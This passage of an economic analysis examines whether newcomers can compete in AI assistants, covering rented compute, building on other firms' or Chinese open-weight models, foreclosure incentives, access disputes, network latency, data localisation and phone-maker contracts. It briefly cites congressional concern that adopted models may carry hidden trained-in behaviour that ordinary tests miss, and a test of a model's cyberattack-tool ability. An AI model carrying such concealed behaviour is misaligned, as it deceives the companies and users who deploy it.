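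The best evidence that a company will rent capacity to a rival is Colossus 1. SpaceX owned the data centre and could have used it for its own assistant, Grok, but it rented the whole site to Anthropic. Presumably Anthropic was willing to pay more for the chips than SpaceX earned from using them for Grok. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive capacity in the third quarter is also consistent with this.

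But high earnings alone do not shut anyone out, because the price depends on how many chips the high earners want. Suppose 100 chips are for rent. One company wants 60 and would pay up to $8 an hour for each, a second wants 30 and would pay up to $5, and a newcomer wants 40 and would pay up to $3. The first two companies take 90, the newcomer gets the last 10, and everyone pays $3. If the first company wants 80 instead, it and the second take all 100, the price rises to $5, and the newcomer gets none. The result would be the same if the first company would pay only $6.

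The average revenue per chip also overstates what a company will bid for one more chip. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, but only about $1.26 for each dollar it added to that spending. If it added much more capacity without finding better uses for it, the extra revenue might not cover the rent.

Whether a newcomer can rent capacity depends largely on how much of the world's compute the leading companies will want. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18 per cent of it at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the world's compute triples each year and the two companies' compute quadruples. They would then take about 27 per cent of the compute added in the first year, 48 per cent in the third and 86 per cent in the fifth. To keep up that pace afterwards, they would need the whole industry to grow as fast as they do, and companies would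 have to more than double their spending on chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI doubts that this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

In 2026, most new chips still go to other companies. Many of those companies are incumbents that use the chips themselves or have already promised them to someone, so a newcomer can rent less capacity than these percentages suggest.

A small newcomer does not need much capacity. Renting as many H100s as there were chips in DeepSeek's 278 servers would cost $53 million a year at the October 2026 index price. The same number of much faster B300s would cost $211 million a year at their late November price, which a start-up with good investors could afford. Investors can also pay the rent on chips that do not yet bring in enough revenue to cover it, as they did for OpenAI and Anthropic.

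The shortage is much harder on a newcomer that succeeds. To grow as OpenAI did, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years, it would need more than a gigawatt from suppliers whose capacity is largely committed, and it would probably have to sign long contracts before it had the revenue to support them. It could instead rent at short notice, as Anthropic did, but it would pay a premium for the capacity to serve each additional customer.

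## Can a newcomer avoid the cost by using someone else's model?

A newcomer can skip the $1.5 billion training run and most of the chips by building its assistant on a model another company has trained. It can pay that company for each token, run an open-weight model on rented servers, or put a small model on the user's own device.

### Paying per token

Model companies sell access through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The newcomer builds the app, passes its users' questions to the model company and pays for the tokens used. It has almost no sunk costs, because it pays the model company only when people use the app.

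The price includes the seller's profit. At DeepSeek's 2025 list prices for R1, a chat user who gets ten answers a day would cost the newcomer about $6.10 a year, while the servers would cost DeepSeek about 95 cents. The strongest models cost far more. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens written by Claude Opus 4.5, or about $46 a year for the same user, not counting the tokens the model reads. A $20 monthly subscription easily covers that, but not a user whose agent needs 100 times the tokens, who would cost $610 a year even at DeepSeek's prices.

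For this money the newcomer gets the same model as the owner's other customers, so there is no quality gap unless the owner keeps its best model back. A company can evidently become very valuable using other firms' models. Cursor, a coding tool, bought models from OpenAI for nearly four years, and SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

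### Running an open-weight model on rented servers

Renting the ten or so H100 chips needed to hold one copy of GLM-5.2 costs $240,000 a year at the October 2026 index price, however few people use them. A service with about 40,000 chat users would pay the same amount at DeepSeek's 2025 per-token prices, so paying per token is cheaper for a smaller service and renting is cheaper for a larger one. Hosting companies also sell access to open-weight models by the token, and many of these companies have no assistant of their own.

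The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by only months. In September 2026, an American developer tested a model released by Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM, and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this test to argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The gap may be wider in other kinds of work.

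Republicans Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, spent seven months examining why American companies adopt these models. Their case studies were Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Anysphere reportedly built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. These products are narrower than ChatGPT,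 but a newcomer could build a general assistant in the same way.

The chairmen object on security grounds that a company that adopts a model also takes on whatever its developer trained into it, which ordinary tests may not reveal. A model is also hard to trace once engineers have adapted it, renamed it and passed it into other products. The chairmen compare the use of Chinese models with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei through rural phone networks. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open-weight models.

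In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts replied that the inquiry was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper, but the chairmen concede part of the experts' point. They accept that no American developer matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility, and that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

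The comparison with Huawei seems too strong for a single company. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. That would be expensive, but far less so than rebuilding a phone network. Hidden behaviour in a model is a harder problem, because hosting the model in the United States does not remove it.

For a newcomer, the more immediate risk is losing access to the next version. Nobody can switch off a copy it has already downloaded, but that copy will become outdated. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. American customers may also object to Chinese models. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may drop its Chinese models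 because of geopolitical risk.

### Running a small model on the user's device

A model on the user's phone costs the newcomer nothing to serve, since the user supplies the chip and the electricity. Apple runs a model of about 3 billion parameters on recent iPhones, and since 2025 it has let other companies' apps use it for free. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.5 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the space GLM-5.2 needs.

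Apple's model can summarise a message or sort notes, but the company said in 2025 that it had not designed the model as a chatbot for general knowledge. Larger computers can run better models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were less than a year behind the leading ones. The gap on a phone, which has much less memory, is probably still well over a year.

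Phones are even less suited to running agents. A phone that read 1,000 tokens a second would need more than two minutes to read the 142,000 tokens of a typical coding-agent turn the first time. A newcomer could run easy requests on the phone and pay a supplier to handle the hard ones. This would lower its bill, but it would still need the supplier.

### When does it pay to cut off a rival?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their models and also offer assistants of their own. Like a cloud company that rents chips to a competitor, each would lose income by cutting off a rival but could win some of its users. Cutting off the rival pays if:

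share of the rival's users who switch to the owner × margin on each of the owner's users > margin on supplying each of the rival's users

Suppose the owner earns $10 from each user of its own assistant and $4 from each user it supplies through the rival. If it cuts off the rival and half of the rival's users switch to its assistant, it gains an average of $5 for every $4 it gives up. If only 30 per cent switch, it gains $3 for every $4. It breaks even at 40 per cent.

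The share who switch is low if the rival can quickly move to another model of similar quality, because most of its users then have no reason to leave. An open-weight model five months behind the best is therefore useful even to a newcomer that never runs it, because it limits what the newcomer would lose if its supplier withdrew. The share is higher when users came for one particular model, or when the rival has built its product so closely around that model that moving would take months.

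An owner can also keep supplying the rival but make the service slightly worse, with slower answers or later access to new features. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses this case with a formal model in which a single company sells access to its AI model and also runs its own app. Identical rivals each decide whether to enter after seeing the terms. Users then choose among the apps by price and quality, and an app's quality depends partly on the AI model and partly on its developer's own work.

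The difference between the service the owner gives itself and the service it gives rivals comes out as:

gap = (1/γ) × { α·m·S·[(1 − S) + s] − p·ρ·η/q }

Here α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the owner's margin on its own app, S is that app's market share and s is each rival's share. The symbol p is the price of access, q is the quality of service rivals receive, and ρ is the probability that a rival enters. The parameter η measures how strongly ρ depends on q, and γ sets how quickly better service becomes more expensive.

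The first part is what the owner gains from having the better app, and the second is the income it loses when poor service drives rivals away. The owner favours itself when the gain is larger than the loss. As in the simple condition, a high margin on its own app makes this more likely, and a high price for access makes it less likely.

A gap does not prove that the owner is harming anyone. Much of the first part comes from improving its own app, which any company would want to do. If the owner has 40 per cent of the market and 20 rivals have 3 per cent each, the term for improving its own app is 20 times as large as the term for holding rivals back.

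Besanson also applies the model to real companies, with less convincing results. The paper reports gaps of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer assistant, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in its own derivation, the quality the owner gives itself is α·m·S·(1 − S)/γ, where S is market share. With the paper's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and γ = 1), this cannot exceed 0.08 at any market share, so the gap cannot be 0.27. The limit for OpenAI is about 0.09. Besanson presents the figures as a rough ranking of risk rather than estimates, but even the ranking must rest more on judgement than on the formula.

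The most important limit is that the model has only one supplier. By Besanson's figures, Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use of models through APIs in April 2026, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent. Besanson argues that a product designed around one model can still be locked in to it, but accepts that the danger shrinks where software lets customers switch suppliers easily. Easier switching means a higher η in the formula.

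An extension of the model covers a supplier that treats rivals well until they depend on it. If switching suppliers would cost a rival $5 million, the supplier can make its service worse until the rival is almost $5 million worse off, and the rival will still stay.

### Three disputes over access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another start-up bought Windsurf, and Claude became available in Windsurf again.

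Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons.

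The third dispute concerned Cursor. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it distrusted Elon Musk's companies. It said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

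SpaceX also had its own models to offer. Cursor had been shipping Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceXAI, since July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI did not cut Cursor off at the November deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models under stricter rules on how SpaceX may use their output.

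In all three cases, the customer was a leading AI developer, or belonged or seemed about to belong to one, rather than an independent newcomer. The foreclosure condition does not explain the Cursor case well either, because OpenAI has its own coding tool, Codex, and would have gained from Cursor's decline, yet it planned to let developers keep using its models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Fear of distillation is a better explanation. But the Windsurf case would worry any newcomer, because Windsurf lost its supply over a sale that never happened.

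### Should model companies have to serve rivals on equal terms?

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose three duties for a model company that competes with the many products that depend on it. The company would have to give outside customers service as good as it gives its own apps, and offer similar customers similar terms. It would also have to keep records of how its assistant chooses among tools or services for users, so that an auditor could check for favouritism.

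To enforce the first duty, auditors would send the same requests through the company's own app and through its API. They would flag any difference in delays or refusals that stayed above about 15 per cent over a seven-day window, unless the company had documented a good reason for it.

The capacity objection is strongest during a shortage. Suppose a company receives 100 requests, 60 from its own app and 40 from rivals' apps, but can serve only 90. If it serves its own users first, it turns away 10 of the rivals' requests. Under equal treatment, it turns away 6 of its own and 4 of the rivals'. That is much better for the rivals, but it gives the company less reason to build capacity. Besanson therefore concludes that a rule should tolerate some difference in treatment, though the model does not determine how much.

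The safety objection concerns models that a company does not want to release widely. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about a dozen partners because of the model's hacking ability. The partners included Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic was not simply keeping the model from competitors. Besanson would allow such limits if the company publishes its reasons, admits every organisation with a comparable need and explains what would lead to a wider release. These conditions seem reasonable, although a company that sets its own safety threshold could set it unnecessarily high.

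The hardest objection to a duty to supply is that customers could abuse their access. Distillation looks much like ordinary use, and the House chairmen say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models. A duty that forced OpenAI to supply a company that had admitted to distilling its models would be hard to defend, and both versions of the proposal allow measures against abuse. But if a supplier alone decides what counts as abuse, it can use the exception against any rival that trains its own models.

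Even if DeepSeek charged every customer the same price, a newcomer would pay $6.10 a year to serve a chat user whom DeepSeek's own app could serve for 95 cents.

American courts are unlikely to impose such duties, because the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision made them reluctant to force companies to deal with rivals. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which already puts fairness duties on the largest platforms, is a more likely basis for such rules. A narrower rule requiring a minimum notice period would avoid most of the objections. Cursor had 76 days to prepare, but Windsurf had fewer than five, which is very little time to move a product to another model.

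## How much does a global network matter?

A newcomer with a model and the chips to run it still has to get its answers to users who may be on another continent. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own networks that do this, and no newcomer has a comparable one.

### Cables, backbones and nearby servers

When someone opens a Google service, their internet provider hands the request to Google at an edge location, a site where Google's network meets other networks. Google's own backbone then carries the request to a data centre, often through undersea cables. Google exchanges traffic with more than 5,700 internet providers and other networks, according to Google Cloud's *Modern network for AI-era applications and workloads*.

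Google also places servers inside internet providers' networks to store copies of popular material. These servers typically supply 70 to 90 per cent of the traffic that can be served from copies (Google's *Introduction to GGC*). Meta does the same, and Netify's *Meta CDN* reports Meta delivery servers in 208 countries and territories.

The companies publish the size of their networks. The table's figures for Google come from *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026). The figures for Microsoft and for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, come from their infrastructure pages. Meta's figures come from a 2024 talk by its engineers, as summarised in Converge Digest's *Meta's Networking @Scale*. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where customers can choose to run their software.

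| Company | Fibre | Cloud regions | Edge locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | nearly 20 million km | 39 | more than 750 |
| Google | more than 10 million km | 43 | more than 200 |
| Microsoft | more than 800,000 km | more than 80, including announced ones | more than 190 |
| Meta | "millions of miles" | none, but more than 25 data centres | 85 |

The fibre totals are hard to compare because a company can count the length of each cable or of every fibre inside it, and can include fibre it does not yet use. Google's *How we built Cloud WAN to support businesses* gave a total of 2 million miles (3.2 million km) for fibre in use, less than a third of the company's current figure.

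Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have publicly invested in more than 60 undersea cables, up from 20 in 2017 (Mauldin, 2026, *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*). Amazon owns the least, with stakes in projects totalling about 30,000 km, most of them unfinished (Sherwood News, *Big Tech's most important infrastructure is at the bottom of the sea*). The big content and cloud companies together used 75 per cent of the world's working international capacity in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the hyperscalers' networks to reach users, but both are building private links between their most important data centres (Mauldin, 2026, *Connecting the AI Revolution*).

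### What a chat answer needs

Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 10,000 km of optical fibre, so a question and its answer spend about 100 milliseconds travelling to and from a data centre that far away. An assistant that writes 100 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to write a 500-token answer. Moving the data centre close to the user would therefore shorten the wait by about 2 per cent.

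The real delay is longer, because cables do not run in straight lines and a phone has to open an encrypted connection before it can send the question. Opening the connection usually takes two extra round trips, which brings the total to 300 milliseconds. An edge location can remove most of the extra delay. The phone connects to a nearby server, which already has a connection to the distant data centre. If a round trip to the nearby server takes 5 milliseconds, the total falls to about 110 milliseconds.

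An assistant's answer is about 2 kilobytes of text. Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, sent 1,000 school mathematics problems to seven models and recorded the network traffic. A question and its answer averaged 7.6 kilobytes, including connection overhead. A minute of high-definition video at 5 megabits a second is 37.5 megabytes, equal to about 4,900 of these exchanges.

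If 500 million users each get ten answers a day, the traffic averages 3.5 gigabits a second. The equipment Meta uses to link its AI data centres can carry 51.2 terabits a second on one pair of fibres, according to Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025). That is about 14,500 times as much.

The common list price for moving data out of a cloud is 9 cents a gigabyte. At that price, the chat traffic would cost about $1.2 million a year, compared with $1.2 billion for the servers. If the same people watched ten minutes of high-definition video a day instead, the traffic would cost $6.2 billion a year at list price, although so large a customer would pay much less. Savings on video justify putting servers inside internet providers' networks, but those servers can do little for chat, because an assistant writes each answer for one person and nobody else will request the same copy.

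AI apps have added little traffic to mobile networks so far. Ericsson, which makes network equipment, measured 29 of them on one mobile network in autumn 2026 and found that they used 0.31 per cent of the data, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*. The share had been 0.06 per cent 18 months earlier.

### What people actually wait for

Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, tested how much distance matters by sending very short questions from seven AWS regions around the world to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which ran in six regions. They collected more than 900,000 measurements of how long the first token took to arrive, in August 2025 and again in January 2026.

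When Martin and Dogar measured delays on Amazon's service in 2026, the typical wait was shortest when a question stayed within one region and generally grew with distance. But for questions from London, Virginia and Oregon, the slowest 5 per cent came back sooner when sent to another continent, apparently because the local servers were at times so busy that queuing took longer than crossing an ocean. Martin and Dogar could not see inside the service, but network delays stayed steady while the waits for a token jumped, which supports their explanation.

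The choice of model matters much more. In one test in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 took a median of 0.9 seconds to produce its first token with minimal reasoning and 22.3 seconds with high reasoning. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured median times of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds for the first characters to appear on the user's screen, and the differences came mainly from the model and the company serving it. Answer length also matters. In the 4.4 million chatbot replies that *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed, a reply twice as long took about 50 per cent longer.

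Network delays can be much longer than the minimum set by the speed of light. *GORGO* (2026) puts the delay between cloud regions at 10 milliseconds to one second. A user on one of the slowest routes would notice the delay, particularly with a fast model. But a company can avoid a bad route by renting servers elsewhere, so for plain chat a newcomer loses very little by having no network of its own.

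### Spoken conversation and live video

In conversation, people usually leave gaps of well under a second, and longer pauses begin to feel awkward. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) estimates that a voice assistant needs 150 to 300 milliseconds to detect that the speaker has finished and turn the speech into text, about 500 for the model's first token, and 100 to 200 to start producing sound. These steps take 750 to 1,000 milliseconds in total, which leaves at most 250 for the network if the reply is to start within a second.

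*Voice-Light* (2026) describes a test of an experimental voice agent by its developer, using a browser in Germany and servers elsewhere in Europe. The median delay between the end of the user's speech and the first sound leaving the server was 758 milliseconds. Sending the sound to the browser and playing it took another 95, for a total of about 850. With the servers 10,000 km further away, the total would be about 950, close to the point where users begin to mind. The test covered only 36 replies to one person.

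A voice assistant that has to look something up exceeds the latency budget anyway. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) found that one call to an outside tool added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in all three systems it compared. The latency figures that two of the systems reported also left out most of the network delay, so published response times for voice assistants may be too low.

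A newcomer can shorten the distance to its users by renting servers on several continents. At the October 2026 index price, renting chips for a copy of GLM-5.2 in each of five places would cost $1.2 million a year. Keeping the chips busy is harder, because a small company may not have several hundred simultaneous users in every region. This makes voice more expensive for a small newcomer than for a large one, whether or not either owns cables.

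Live video, in which a user points a phone's camera at something and talks about it, adds a lot of data. If 50 million people did this for ten minutes a day at 5 megabits a second, the traffic would average 1.7 terabits a second, about 500 times that of the chat service with 500 million users. Even so, a newcomer could rent the capacity. AWS reports that Amazon's content delivery network recently peaked at 268 terabits a second. Cloud companies also rarely charge for incoming data, which makes up most of this video traffic.

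The mobile connection is more often the weak point. *Artic* (2026) describes a video assistant that researchers built and tested while walking around. When the user stepped into a lift, the available bandwidth fell to 1.23 megabits a second. The software took more than a second to detect the drop and reduce the video quality, and the delay reached 1.4 seconds. A private backbone such as Google's would not have helped, because the problem arose before the video would have reached it.

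### Agents that make many calls

The median coding session in vLLM's summary has 43 round trips, which would add 4.3 seconds of network delay at 100 milliseconds each. Generating the session's 19,000 tokens would take 190 seconds at 100 tokens a second, so distance again adds about 2 per cent.

The model reads 142,000 tokens in a typical turn, which come to roughly 570 kilobytes if the software does not compress them. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second needs 0.23 seconds to send them, more than twice the travel time. The uploads for the whole session total 24 megabytes, less than a minute of high-definition video.

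Distance matters much more when an agent makes many small lookups and must finish each before starting the next. A thousand such lookups in a database 10,000 km away would take 100 seconds in travel time alone. If the agent ran in the same data centre as the database, the travel time would almost disappear. A newcomer can arrange this by renting servers from the cloud company that its customer already uses.

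*Say Hello to the Internet of AI* (om.co, 2026) reports disagreement about how much traffic agents will create. Chuck Robbins expects agents to work continuously and keep traffic permanently high, which would be profitable for Cisco, the network equipment maker he runs. Dean Bubley, an independent analyst, expects most of the traffic to stay inside companies' networks and on the backbones between data centres, with little reaching homes or offices. If Bubley is right, most of the extra traffic will run on networks that incumbents own, and newcomers will have to rent capacity there or lay their own links.

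### Moving data between data centres and clouds

Training needs far bigger networks than serving does. When one site has too little electricity for a large training run, the company can spread the work over several sites, but the chips must then constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Koley and Singh explain that moving data over fibre is much easier than moving electrical power. Meta's network for this purpose connects nearby sites, and the link between just one pair has twice the capacity of the global backbone that Meta built over the previous ten years.

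A newcomer that trains in one rented data centre needs links to other data centres only once it outgrows that site. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building private networks because they have outgrown a single site.

Companies also move data between clouds, for example when they store training data with one provider and rent chips from another. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $90,000 at 9 cents a gigabyte, before any volume discount. The transfer takes 22.2 hours at 100 gigabits a second, according to Koley and Singh, and 0.7 hours at 3.2 terabits a second. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle for 22.2 hours would waste about $610,000 in rent at the October index price, nearly seven times the transfer fee. Engineers avoid most of this waste by copying data before they need the chips.

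Agents pay little to move data out of a customer's cloud. Sending 24 megabytes of session data costs about a fifth of a cent, against 5 to 67 cents for the computing. These transfer fees, which the UK's cloud inquiry criticised, may discourage customers from moving large archives, but they hardly affect which assistant a customer uses.

### When data has to stay in the country

Some laws restrict where companies can store data. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to keep payment records only in India. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows storage outside Europe but restricts transfers to other countries unless the data will have adequate protection there. Many banks, hospitals and public bodies ask for local storage even where no law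 requires it, and governments often require security approvals too.

Newcomers meet these demands by renting cloud capacity. Google Cloud advertises its 43 regions partly as a way to keep data within a country's borders (Google Cloud's *Cloud locations*). Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to Claude and other models, lets customers restrict processing to one geographic area (*HACO*, 2026) and check afterwards which region handled a request. OpenAI has offered European storage to business customers since February 2025.

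Storing conversations locally costs relatively little because they are mostly text. If the customer also wants the model to run in the country, the newcomer needs chips there. Running one copy of GLM-5.2 in each of 20 countries would cost about $4.8 million a year, and many of those chips would be idle at night. The rules stop a country's data from leaving but usually allow other data in, so a company can use the idle chips for requests from customers elsewhere who do not mind where their data goes.

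Chips for the largest models are not available everywhere. Bedrock operated in 30 regions when Martin and Dogar studied it, but only three offered Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's strongest models. A customer who insisted on local processing in most other places would have had to use a weaker model.

Local servers do not settle every objection, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Microsoft is opening "sovereign" cloud regions in Denmark and Saudi Arabia for customers who want more local control, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Builds for Two Worlds* (2026). The CLOUD Act applies to both Google and OpenAI, so a European newcomer such as the French company Mistral may have an advantage over them.

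### Renting a network

A newcomer can buy much of what an incumbent's network does from a delivery network such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Amazon's CloudFront, which runs servers in many cities and carries its customers' traffic. Delivery networks open connections near the user, block attacks and store copies of an app's fixed parts, such as its images and code. They also filter out automated requests, which matters for an assistant with a free version because every fake question it answers uses chip time. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) points out that a delivery network cannot remove the last 100 milliseconds of delay, because the model still runs far away.

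Companies can also rent backbone networks. In April 2025 Google began selling other companies access to the network that carries Gmail, YouTube and its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud opens its global network for enterprise wide-area network use* (2025). A newcomer that does not want to rely on Google or Amazon can use Cloudflare or Akamai, which do not compete with it for users.

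An assistant that relies on another company's network can go offline when that company makes a mistake. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT, the social network X and many other services unavailable to large numbers of people. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed on servers across the network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and Cloudflare needed almost six to fix everything. The fault was not in OpenAI's own servers, but many users could not reach them.

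A newcomer can reduce the risk of an outage by paying two delivery networks and switching between them, though it then has to keep two sets of security rules up to date. Owning the network does not remove the risk either. In October 2021 a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Meta's backbone, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours.

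## What do contracts with device makers decide?

Even if a new assistant's answers reach a phone quickly, the phone's owner still has to use it. The phone's maker controls the button and the wake phrase that start an assistant, as well as the permission to act inside other apps, and often grants these by contract.

### Paying for a place, or selling a model

In a placement contract, an assistant company pays a phone maker to install its assistant or make it the default. Users see the assistant company's name, and the company keeps their conversations, subscriptions and advertising revenue.

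In a supply contract, the phone maker pays for a model and builds its own assistant on it. Users see the phone maker's name, and the supplier may never learn who they are. A rival that supplies a model this way earns money but gains few users. The contract also lets the phone maker offer a much better assistant than it could build alone, and that assistant opens from the button a newcomer would want for its own.

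| Agreement | Who pays | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Google as the default search engine in Apple's Safari | Google pays Apple | around $20 billion in 2022 |
| ChatGPT as an extra source of answers in Siri, from December 2024 | neither | none |
| Gemini models beneath Siri, announced in January 2026 | Apple pays Google | about $1 billion a year |
| Gemini app on Samsung phones, from January 2025 | Google pays Samsung | a fixed monthly sum per device and a share of revenue |
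| Perplexity on Samsung's Galaxy S26, from early 2026 | not public | not public |

### Gemini inside Siri

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Apple said it had compared the alternatives and found Google's technology the most capable. The companies did not publish a price, but press reports put it at about $1 billion a year. That would be about a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search in 2022, and less than the cost of one leading training run.

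Apple presented its new assistant, Siri AI, at its developer conference on 8 June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini*). It runs on five models built from Gemini, according to *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026), and Apple does not offer it in the European Union. People who use Siri AI are Apple's users, not Google's (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). Apple had said in January that its AI features would keep running on its devices and on its own private cloud system.

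iPhone owners can still install any rival assistant, and on recent models they can set the Action button to open it. The side button belongs to Siri, except in Japan, where a new law on smartphone competition led Apple to let users give it to another voice assistant from December 2025.

In Bloomberg Law's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), Madhavi Singh, a competition lawyer at Yale, compares the agreement with the search default deal. Early reports described the Gemini deal as non-exclusive, but the search deal also left Apple free to deal with other search engines, and hardly anyone left Google. Singh doubts that users will be able to change the model beneath Siri. Her wider complaint is that American law requires proof of harm, which appears only after a default has had its effect. She concedes that most people still reach AI through separate apps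 and websites, so Siri is far from the main gateway that Safari was.

Google gains different things from the two deals, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The search default sent Google billions of queries, along with the data and advertising revenue that came with them, whereas the supply contract brings it a fee. A $1 billion fee would not have transformed a leading newcomer either, since Anthropic was earning $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

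Singh's stronger point is that such contracts can discourage Apple from competing. Google's search payments gave Apple a reason not to build a search engine, and a good model at a modest price gives it less reason to develop its own model. The market may therefore lose a possible competitor with the money and devices to succeed.

Apple reportedly considered building Siri on Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price rising steeply. OpenAI reportedly chose not to become Apple's supplier because it was planning its own device. If these reports are right, newcomers had a chance at the contract and lost or declined it over price and strategy. Google could still have had an advantage, since a company that owns its chips can afford to charge less.

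### Samsung sells to several companies

Samsung's contracts with Google cover the placement of Google's apps on Samsung devices. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, testified at the remedies hearing in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to install the Gemini app, under a contract lasting at least two years. A government lawyer called the monthly payment enormous.

Google loosened its terms just before that hearing. On 19 April 2025 it signed a new US revenue-sharing agreement with Samsung that ran only until the end of September. Under the agreement, Google paid separately for each device and each access point, meaning each place where a user can start a search or an assistant (PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*). Google also wrote to Samsung, Motorola and two mobile carriers to confirm that they were free to distribute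 other companies' AI products.

The older terms had their clearest effect at Motorola. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity, a start-up whose assistant answers questions with links to its sources, told the court that Motorola wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant on its new phones but could not get out of its obligations to Google. Motorola installed the app without making it the default. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that his company had also approached Android phone makers, and that talks with Samsung never reached concrete terms.

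Perplexity did better with Samsung the following year. Owners of the Galaxy S26, which went on sale in early 2026, can call up Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex" and use it inside Samsung's own apps for notes, photos and the calendar. Samsung also uses Perplexity to supply web answers for its own assistant, Bixby, so Perplexity has both a placement contract and a supply contract with Samsung. The phones also carry Gemini. Perplexity, though much smaller than OpenAI, got onto one of the most popular ranges of Android phones once Samsung was free to carry more than one assistant and had a reason to avoid depending on Google.

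### Why the incumbent can bid more

Suppose a phone maker auctions the exclusive right to put an assistant on its phones, and its customers have no other way to get one. An incumbent would earn $30 a user if its assistant were the only one on the phones. If a newcomer got in, competition would lower prices and each company would earn $10 a user.

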